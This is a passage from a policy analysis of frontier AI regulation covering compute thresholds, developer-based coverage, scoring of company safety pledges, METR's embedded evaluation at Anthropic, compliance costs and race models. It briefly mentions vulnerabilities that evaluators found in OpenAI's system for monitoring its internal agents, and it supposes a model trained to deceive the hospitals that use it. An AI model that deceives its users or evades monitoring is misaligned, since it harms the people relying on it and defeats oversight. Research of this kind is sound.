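Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another way to stay under a compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the smaller model can acquire comparable abilities with so much less computation that it may never reach the threshold.

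Better designs have a similar effect. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on each token, and only those count in the formula. Its training on 14.8 trillion tokens comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold.

Governments can change the threshold, though some more easily than others. EU officials can raise or lower it, and they can designate a model below it for other reasons, such as having at least 10,000 registered business users. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust who is covered. The final law only has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes each year from 2027, and these take effect only if legislators pass them. Because legislatures move slowly, California's threshold will probably be out of date more often than the EU's.

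### How many models cross each line

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 FLOP as of July 2024. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. Only xAI's Grok-3 was clearly above 10^26. Claude Opus 4 may also have been, but this was speculative.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how these numbers would grow. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

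| Threshold | By the end of 2026 | By the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP (US states) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| At least a tenth of the largest model's computation (new models that year) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar median of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one. Its median for 2030 is over 200. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. In 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* still described only a handful as above the threshold. Many developers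 don't publish their compute figures, so it is hard to tell which is more accurate.

These are counts of models, and the number of companies should grow more slowly because each company releases several. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. A regulator that reviews one safety framework per company could probably handle 81 models, but a regulator that tests every model before release would need a much larger staff.

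The last row of the table describes a threshold that moves with the frontier. If the largest model so far had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the rule would cover new models above 5 × 10^25. This keeps the regulator's workload steady, but a model that was dangerous last year is still dangerous after somebody trains a bigger one. Toner and Fist distinguish models that push the limits of what AI can do from models above some level of risk. They prefer to target the first group, mainly so that governments can see what is coming. A moving threshold suits that purpose, but a rule meant to keep weapons knowledge from spreading needs a fixed one.

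### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law cover large AI developers instead of particular models. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration.

The best argument for regulating developers rather than individual models is that rules about individual models can miss many of the dangers, because those dangers don't come from a single model. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large model, even if each falls below the compute threshold.

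Covering the company also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust existing models, combine them and give them new tools, and demanding a full report for every small change makes little sense. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found in its models, and separately when it makes a decision likely to increase those models' abilities a lot.

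Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with American finance, where many rules depend on the size of the institution because financial products change quickly and a failure in an institution's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve one product at a time, and a pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after the pill leaves the factory.

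A company could try to avoid being covered by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related firms as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, such a split would be easy to spot.

The American state laws combine the 10^26 line with a revenue test that counts a company together with its affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this kind of combination could be a sensible intermediate step. However, revenue seems a worse measure than research spending, because a start-up that had raised several billion dollars and sold nothing would escape the heavier duties in California but would be covered under the $1 billion research-spending test.

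*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cautions against triggers based on general company size. Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by headcount, while a huge firm in another industry could fall under the rules merely for experimenting with AI. A test based on AI research spending largely avoids these two mistakes. It does less to address the risk, which the report illustrates with DeepSeek, that a small company can build an influential and risky model.

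Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may cover too little. They would still want special rules for the largest developers if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, but they admit they have no very good answer for other developers in that case. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, much as Kapoor and Narayanan do.

### Covering the use

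In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and would apply strict standards to even basic functions if a large model performed them. A rule based on uses answers this objection because it would not cover low-risk tasks, such as writing birthday poems, even when a large model performs them.

But such a rule can cover far more businesses than a rule on developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a Texas bill of 2025, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI that could materially affect a person's access to services such as banking or to opportunities such as jobs. The bill counted the smaller decisions that lead up to a final one. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. (Their example is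 a small business, although the bill exempted at least some small firms.)

A narrower bill could avoid that result, so the example mostly shows the need for careful drafting. The more basic problem is that rules on uses address some dangers too late. If training has given a model a tendency to deceive people, a hospital that buys it is unlikely to notice and may itself be deceived. Rules on uses work better for hiring or lending, where the harm depends mostly on what the user does.

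### Small firms, open weights and foreign developers

Compute thresholds exempt most small firms for now because they can't afford to cross them, but more will cross them as training gets cheaper. Under California's revenue test, a smaller company above 10^26 FLOP has to publish only a short report about each model, though it must still report serious incidents. A $1 billion spending test would exempt that company completely.

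The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to such exemptions, arguing that SB 53 should address "model risk, not developer size" and citing DeepSeek. They have a point, although their larger members would like competitors to carry the same burden. Anthropic supported the exemption, arguing that smaller companies are less likely to build powerful models. The legislature found that smaller developers "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that it might then need another law. The exemption is easiest to defend for expensive duties such as yearly audits. A duty to report incidents costs little when nothing has gone wrong, so there is less reason to exempt anyone from it.

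In Europe, developers who publish their models' weights are exempt from some duties if the licence is free and open and they don't make money from the model, unless the model poses systemic risk (CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*). SB 53 has no such exemption, and its definition of deploying a model includes letting others copy or modify it.

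The trade groups' main complaint here was that other people routinely adapt published models, sometimes in ways that increase the risk. The groups wanted SB 53 to specify that the original developer is not responsible for versions that unrelated parties have substantially changed. A rule on how models are used would suit open-weight developers better because it would place most duties on the businesses that use the adapted model.

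Under EU rules, someone who adapts a model usually becomes its provider if the change used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If they can't know or estimate the original figure and the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. For Llama 3.1-405B, a third of the training computation would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, so hardly anyone who fine-tunes a model will qualify as a provider. This is good for start-ups, but someone who removes a model's safeguards may also stay well below the threshold.

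The American state laws formally cover foreign developers. Crowell & Moring read them as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. DLA Piper (2026) notes that New York's act refers to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, while California's sets no minimum level of activity there. To enforce these laws, a state can threaten to fine a company that has customers and bank accounts in America, but it has much less leverage over one that publishes its weights from abroad and earns nothing in America. Changing the trigger for coverage would not help with that.

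## Checking whether developers' conduct changes

Even a standard that covers the right companies achieves nothing unless it changes how they behave. It is hard to show that a standard caused a change, because a company that tests its models after promising to do so may have intended to test them anyway, and outsiders usually see only what the company chooses to publish.

### Scoring the White House pledges of 2023

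In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Their promises included letting testers attack their models to find weaknesses, protecting model weights, and labeling AI-generated images and audio. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept these promises.

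They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its weights to the staff who need it. They then searched what each company had published about itself up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed on 75.6% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

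The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (The results section gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right if none of the other five companies earned more than two of the three points.) Some of these zeros are less alarming than they look, because several signatories mostly don't develop models and companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret. But each of the three points went to at least one company, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

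Some high scores are also misleading. Labelling AI-made images and sound had the highest average score, 92.2%, partly because half of the companies make no models that produce them and got the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal, so Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there.

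The scores therefore measure disclosure, so a company that keeps its promises without publicizing it scores too low, and one that publishes a good document and ignores it scores too high. Nobody scored the same companies before they signed, so there is also no baseline. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which it would want to advertise anyway. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge suited the first group's business practices better. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies were willing to sign, rather than any effect of signing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report, six months after making a pledge, what they have done about it, which would at least make it easier to distinguish the effect of signing from the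 willingness to sign.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgment. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators. They worked from public documents and a survey of the companies, and each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 out of 4, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than C- on existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

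An expert can recognise an empty policy that would pass a checklist, but experts also bring their own views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, complained to Axios that the approach penalises open-source work. All three companies that failed had ignored the survey, so it is hard to know how much of an F reflects bad practice rather than a failure to respond.

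The Future of Life Institute hopes that publicly comparing companies will pressure them to improve. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey is already affecting discussions inside the companies. He noted that five of the nine had answered it, after little initial interest, but answering a survey is weak evidence of safer conduct. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but nobody has shown that the Index caused either change.

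### When a pledge becomes expensive

Companies give up little by publishing a document, but a leading company that keeps a promise to stop building a model once it becomes too dangerous could lose its position. Such a promise is therefore a much better test of whether pledges bind anyone. The Index reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels.

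Anthropic made the change in 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing the risks of stronger models. The Future of Life Institute calls the revision a "walk-back" and recommends that Anthropic reverse it. Some of the four companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. A serious argument for this is that a company that stops alone may give the lead to less careful rivals without making anyone safer. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic would be making that judgment itself, when it had the most to lose by stopping.

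The reviewers described the changes as moving the goalposts and said they had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said that companies used to promise to have suitable safety measures in place before releasing a system, but now plan to release it even if it is demonstrably unsafe. A conditional pledge may still be more honest than an unconditional one the company would have broken, but it offers little protection in a race, where some competitor is always carrying on.

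A company can also keep a pledge in place without giving anyone the power to enforce it. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisory group. The reviewers could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

### Normalization of deviance

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for how the companies could break promises they had meant to keep. In normalization of deviance, people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they come to regard the breach as normal.

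The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. By then, the burden of proof had shifted from those who wanted to launch to those who wanted to wait, who had to show that the shuttle was unsafe.

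Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms behind this kind of drift, and think all of them are at work in AI companies:

- **Production pressure.** Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, so a test that might delay a release becomes unwelcome.
- **False assurance from success.** People treat each model released without a disaster as evidence that the next one will be safe.
- **Structural secrecy.** Staff who find a problem work in a different part of the company from those who decide on releases, and the warning may never arrive or may carry no authority.
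- **Weakening oversight.** Outside checks lose their independence, as the FAA's did at Boeing. AI companies mostly write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, so they have little independent oversight to lose.

The comparison is plausible, but Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that three famous disasters can't show how often such drift ends badly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. If drift is that common, most of it presumably ends without a catastrophe.

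A company may also revise its safety policy because it has learned something. Barkett and colleagues suggest that revisions that come from learning should follow new safety information, while those that come from drift should follow competitors' moves. Researchers could test this on the published versions of each company's policy, though Barkett and colleagues leave that work for later. A pause that depends on what competitors do looks like drift. Anthropic's decision in November to postpone training its next model looks less like drift, since it slowed the company down in the middle of a race, but two cases aren't enough to settle much.

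### Whether good practice spreads

Amodei's "race to the top" predicts that rivals will copy the practices that win recruits, which is roughly the opposite of drift. He says rivals respond "almost without fail", and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

The evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own experience. He doesn't identify the practices, the rivals or the dates, so nobody can check the claim. He also has an obvious reason to believe it, because the theory is part of his justification for founding Anthropic.

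Some outside evidence is consistent with this. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes advice on safety practices, averaged 74.4% in the study by Wang and colleagues, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. But the members include most of the largest developers, which have more staff to write documents and more critics asking for them. The Index reviewers also found that five companies had published or updated fuller safety frameworks. They connected this with approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe, so the change is at least as good an argument for legislation as for market forces. And if companies imitate one another, they may also imitate retreats, which would help explain why all four big developers loosened their pause pledges.

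Departures, like hiring, can put pressure on a developer. Several safety researchers left OpenAI publicly from 2024 onwards, including Jan Leike, who had led its alignment work. Barkett and colleagues treat these departures as possible evidence of drift. On Amodei's theory, they should also have pushed OpenAI to improve, but showing that would require evidence of which practices changed afterwards and why.

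The race to the top probably works best for practices that recruits and customers can see and rivals can easily copy, such as publishing a safety framework. It should do much less to protect model weights, because few outsiders can observe how well they are protected. A study that recorded when each company adopted a dozen practices, and whether a law, a scandal or a hiring problem came first, would be more useful than further anecdotes.

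### The first year of the transparency laws

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state transparency laws in force during 2026, and the state has not yet published its first report on incidents, so there is little record to judge. For now, outsiders must rely mainly on the frameworks that companies publish. The Index reviewers, whose evidence stops in early June, found these frameworks fuller than before, but some lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

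Those omissions weaken the law because it holds each company to the framework that the company wrote. At xAI, the reviewers found no procedure for deciding on release when a model crosses the company's danger thresholds. If a framework lacks one, the company can release a model that crosses a threshold without breaking any promise the attorney general could enforce.

The number of fines will be a poor measure of success, because a year with no fines could mean that companies kept their promises or that the promises were too vague to break. It would be more informative to check which of the promises each company made before January 2026 it left in its framework once breaking them became illegal.

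### Evaluators inside the company

Scorecards and published frameworks both depend on what a company decides to reveal. Embedded evaluators are meant to avoid this problem by having roughly an employee's access to the company and publishing their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive such access. Amodei had promised this a month earlier, so in this case, at least, a pledge quickly led to visible action.

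METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and in May METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a poor sample size and framing. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people looked much more closely at how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

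Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimates vary a lot with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's combined benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
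| The same index under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR reasonably gave this estimate little weight, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the result.

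The access did reveal something that the public could not have learned from Anthropic. In August the company had publicly reported that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but still thought a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

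However, the public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding research back. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason when speed is part of the danger, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same one. METR was free to report that redactions had affected its findings, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. But they can't tell whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

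Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. It could refuse individual requests, and midway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. The omission is worrying for supporters of Amodei's proposed speed limits, because evaluators would need such figures to catch a company that relabelled its research to avoid the wait.

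METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. A more serious problem is that METR depends on companies for continued access, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect that access. Barkett and colleagues would prefer evaluators who don't depend on developers for access or money and who can publish their own findings, much as America's air-crash investigators do. A law could guarantee access and require the company to give the unredacted report to a public agency, which would protect trade secrets without leaving METR as the only outsider who has seen the evidence.

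There is less evidence that evaluators change what a company does. In the clearest example, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones affecting systems in use, but METR has not verified the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny.

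## Testing whether a standard does more harm than good

A standard can change what AI developers do and still leave people worse off. It may keep safety staff busy with the wrong risks, or block products whose value exceeds the harm it prevents. It may also protect the largest companies from competition. Overreach can also provoke a political backlash and make a country fall behind its rivals, which later sections cover. Most of the evidence comes from older rules in other industries, because AI laws have not been in force long enough to provide much.

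### Effort spent on the wrong risks

Amodei warns in a footnote to his June essay that unimportant requirements can take up 95% of compliance work. He says Anthropic has seen this several times in its own voluntary frameworks, and calls it "a very likely outcome" of a rigid list. He gives no records of staff time, so the figure is an experienced manager's impression rather than a measurement.

A standard could plausibly get in the way of safety work. Someone has to run, document and sign off every test on the list, even after it has stopped producing useful information, and this often falls to the people who would otherwise look for new dangers. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, similarly argues that the RAISE Act may put compliance ahead of safety.

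Amodei's experience counts against long fixed lists more than against standards in general. California's vetoed SB 1047 was closer to such a list. It would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a full shutdown capability before they began training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 concentrates on deployment and lets each company write its own framework, so a company that finds a requirement useless can usually drop it.

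Regulators could also ask each developer to record how many hours a requirement takes and what it uncovers, and then review the time-consuming ones that never find anything. They would need some judgment, because a test for weapons knowledge should find nothing most of the time. But a requirement that takes thousands of hours and couldn't detect a dangerous model is a good candidate for repeal.

### What the AI laws cost to follow

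Cost estimates for AI laws are few and rough. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, expects that such laws could cost billions of dollars across the economy. That estimate draws on a federal plan to make AI developers report to the government and on amendments to California's consumer privacy law. Because the privacy law reaches ordinary businesses in many industries, the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of a law that covers a handful of companies.

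Rinehart also suspects that official estimates are too low. In the version posted on the forum LessWrong, he describes asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours a business would need. They consistently predicted much higher costs than the officials had. AEI's article on New York summarises the earlier work more mildly, as finding similar figures overall but higher continuing costs. In both versions the chatbots' estimates are guesses, because chatbots have no experience of doing compliance work.

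The *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, which is anonymous and unverified, estimates that complying with the RAISE Act would take 2,100 to 2,800 hours of work in the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 hours a year after that, or roughly one full-time employee with some help at the start. At $200 an hour, 2,800 hours would cost $560,000. As amended, the law applies to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), so the first year would cost the smallest of them about 0.1% of its revenue. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, paperwork alone is unlikely to stop such a company from building models.

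However, paperwork is the cheapest part of a standard. A rule that delays a release also reduces the developer's sales and makes customers wait for a better model, and no hourly estimate includes either effect. Penalties can also make a company more cautious than legislators intended. SB 1047 capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the model's computation. For a model that took $500 million of computation, the maximum would be $50 million, compared with SB 53's limit of $1 million.

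### What privacy law did to new products

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows how a broad technology rule can reduce innovation. It requires businesses to get people's consent before using their data, and to let them see, correct and erase it. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law drove out about a third of them and that the number of new apps fell by about half.

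The apps that left did fairly little damage by leaving, because they held only about 3.3% of the market, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* (2022). The drop in new apps mattered more, because nobody can tell in advance which apps people will like, and fewer launches therefore mean fewer successes. The groups of apps launched after the law contained 40% fewer successful ones. Janßen and colleagues estimate that, in the long run, the law cuts the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third, before counting any gain in privacy.

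There was some gain. Weighted by use, the share of new apps that asked for sensitive data fell from 57% to 47%, though it had already been falling. In a survey of 650 German app developers, 85% called administrative burdens a challenge, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in 11 had finished an app and decided not to launch it.

Venture investment also fell. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that the number of monthly venture deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, and by 30.3% among ventures up to three years old. The data end in April 2019, and the effects were larger in the first six months than in the next six, so temporary confusion about what the law required may have caused some of the fall. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues,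 2025) finds that American investors in particular made fewer EU deals. If they put some of that money into American companies instead, comparing the two regions overstates the total loss.

These percentages don't carry over to the American AI laws. GDPR applied to one-person app developers as well as to Google, whereas SB 53 targets the largest AI companies, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would not give up after reading the rules, as an app developer might.

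Once cheaper training brings smaller companies above the compute thresholds, an AI law without a revenue test could still discourage newcomers much as GDPR did. The harm would be hard to see because nobody can count the models that people decided not to build. The app researchers could detect GDPR's effect only because thousands of new apps normally arrive every month, and frontier AI has far too few developers for a similar study.

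### What lawsuits did to medical implants

Liability may also lead a company with only a distant connection to an accident to decide that a small market isn't worth the risk. In the late 1980s, patients began to have serious problems with jaw implants made by a company called Vitek. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and many of the patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. In response, suppliers of similar materials began to leave the implant business, including the parts unrelated to jaws.

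In *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the lawsuits had started, and still found that implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The suppliers' innovation in polymers did not decline, because implants were a tiny part of their sales. Congress exempted material suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patents began a gradual recovery about four or five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the benefit of any injuries avoided.

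AI has a similar supply chain. A frontier developer sells one model to thousands of businesses, including start-ups that could not pay for a serious accident. If an injured patient could sue the developer whenever a small medical software company failed, the developer might refuse to sell to medical companies. Galasso and Luo name AI as a natural setting for this problem. The lesson applies mainly to a duty of care and to the wider question of who pays for misuse, and much less to a duty to publish test results or report incidents.

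Gans cites the same study, with a figure of 35%, as a sign that even the prospect of regulation could delay AI. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the suppliers were reacting to actual lawsuits against a company like themselves. The two earlier large studies that Galasso and Luo review found that greater liability was associated with more research spending and more patents on average, perhaps because companies tried to make safer products.

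Their later work is also more reassuring. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was fighting a major lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new product of the same type. But the firms kept patenting at the usual rate, the decline did not spread to other types of device, and applications recovered soon after the case ended. The devices firms introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than their earlier devices.

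The contrast suggests that liability does the most harm when it falls on a company with little to gain from the risky market. A company that makes the product has a reason to stay in the market and improve the product. For AI, this favours holding developers liable for faults they could have fixed, while being more cautious about holding them liable for everything a customer does.

### Who gains from the rules

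Large companies can benefit from a costly rule if it costs their competitors more. A fixed expense such as a yearly audit is minor for a company with billions in revenue but may put a start-up out of business. Han (2022) warns in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that heavy regulation can leave a few big firms dominating AI for this reason. The fall in investment after GDPR, which hit young ventures hard, is at least consistent with this warning.

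Regulatory capture is a related problem, in which the agency or legislature that is supposed to control an industry comes to serve it instead. This can happen without bribery, because officials who know less than the companies may depend on them for expertise, and a company that offers a finished proposal saves busy legislators a lot of work.

In June 2026, a frontier developer published a complete plan for federal AI policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the plan came out the day after the White House issued an executive order on AI, while the federal government was still looking for an approach. The plan would write the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, which would then preempt, or override, state laws. It would also strengthen the government's Center for AI Standards and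 Innovation, which would evaluate frontier models.

The developer could gain a good deal from this, because it would follow one set of rules instead of several and no state could later impose stricter ones. Small companies might also gain if the federal law kept the exemptions in the state laws. The plan therefore looks more like an attempt to settle for rules the largest companies already follow than an attempt to burden competitors. This kind of capture makes a standard too weak, while critics of overreach usually worry about capture that makes it too burdensome.

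A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of capture, since companies can support both useful and self-serving rules. Stronger evidence would be a large developer lobbying to extend expensive duties to small firms that pose little risk, or defending a requirement after records showed that it was useless. A supposedly general rule that could be met only with one company's methods would also be suspicious. Researchers could look for these signs in lobbying disclosures and successive drafts of bills. So far, state laws put the heaviest duties on the largest developers, so the simple story of incumbents shutting out start-ups doesn't fit these laws well.

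### A model of when a rule is needed

Even an honest, efficient regulator can overreach by discouraging risks that were worth taking. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a mathematical model of an AI race to examine when this happens. Two teams compete for a large prize. A careful team follows safety precautions, while a reckless one skips them and works s times as fast. If both finish at the same time, they share the prize. A reckless team has a probability q of suffering a disaster and losing everything.

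The model counts what each team earns per unit of time, so winning sooner is worth more. Call the earnings of each team 1 when both are careful. If both are reckless, the race ends s times sooner and each team keeps its winnings with probability 1 − q, so each earns s(1 − q) on average. A reckless team with a careful rival takes the whole prize and earns 2s(1 − q), while its rival gets nothing. (These figures leave out the small sums that teams earn and spend along the way.)

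If everyone behaves the same way, reckless development is better for the teams when s(1 − q) is greater than 1, or

q < 1 − 1/s

What the teams will actually do is another matter. In the model, teams copy whoever does well, and the behaviour that spreads is the one that earns more against an even mix of careful and reckless rivals. A careful team averages 1/2 against this mix and a reckless one averages 3s(1 − q)/2. Care therefore spreads without any rule when

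q > 1 − 1/(3s)

Suppose that reckless teams are 1.5 times as fast. The two bounds are then 0.33 and 0.78, and an example from each range shows the difference:

| Chance of disaster (q) | Each team earns if both are careful | Each team earns if both are reckless | A reckless team earns against a careful one | Result without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.35 | 2.7 | Teams are reckless, and better off for it |
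| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Teams are reckless, and worse off for it |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Teams are careful |

Teams need a rule only in the middle range, where each would prefer that both were careful, but a team that slows down alone loses the prize. Adding more teams makes it more likely that at least one of them is reckless and wins, so the middle range grows. With five teams, its upper bound rises from 0.78 to 0.94, while its lower bound stays the same.

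These results assume that the prize is near and much larger than what the teams earn before reaching it. When the prize is far off, Han and colleagues find that teams earn mainly from their current products and can even be too careful, in which case a government should encourage some risks. Frontier developers are racing for a large prize but also earn billions from the models they already sell, so neither case fits them perfectly.

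### Punishing all risk-taking, or only broken promises

A second paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), models careful teams that can punish reckless ones by slowing them down, though this also slows the careful teams. A careful team might, for example, refuse to share research with a reckless competitor or report it to the authorities. Suppose punishment cuts the reckless team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the careful team's from 1 to 0.7. The careful team is now faster and wins.

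This is useful in the middle range, but punishment changes teams' behavior just as effectively when the risk is low. At q = 0.1, it can push teams from earning 1.35 each to earning 1 each, a loss of about a quarter. This is the clearest case of the overreach argument, because the designers get the behavior they wanted but leave everyone in the model poorer by not knowing which range they were in.

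Han and colleagues find that rewards avoid this problem. When careful teams help each other go faster, teams facing a low risk still choose to be reckless. At middling levels of risk, though, punishment usually reduces recklessness at least as well as rewards do. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and accept strong sanctions when people can tell early that the risk is high, as with new aircraft.

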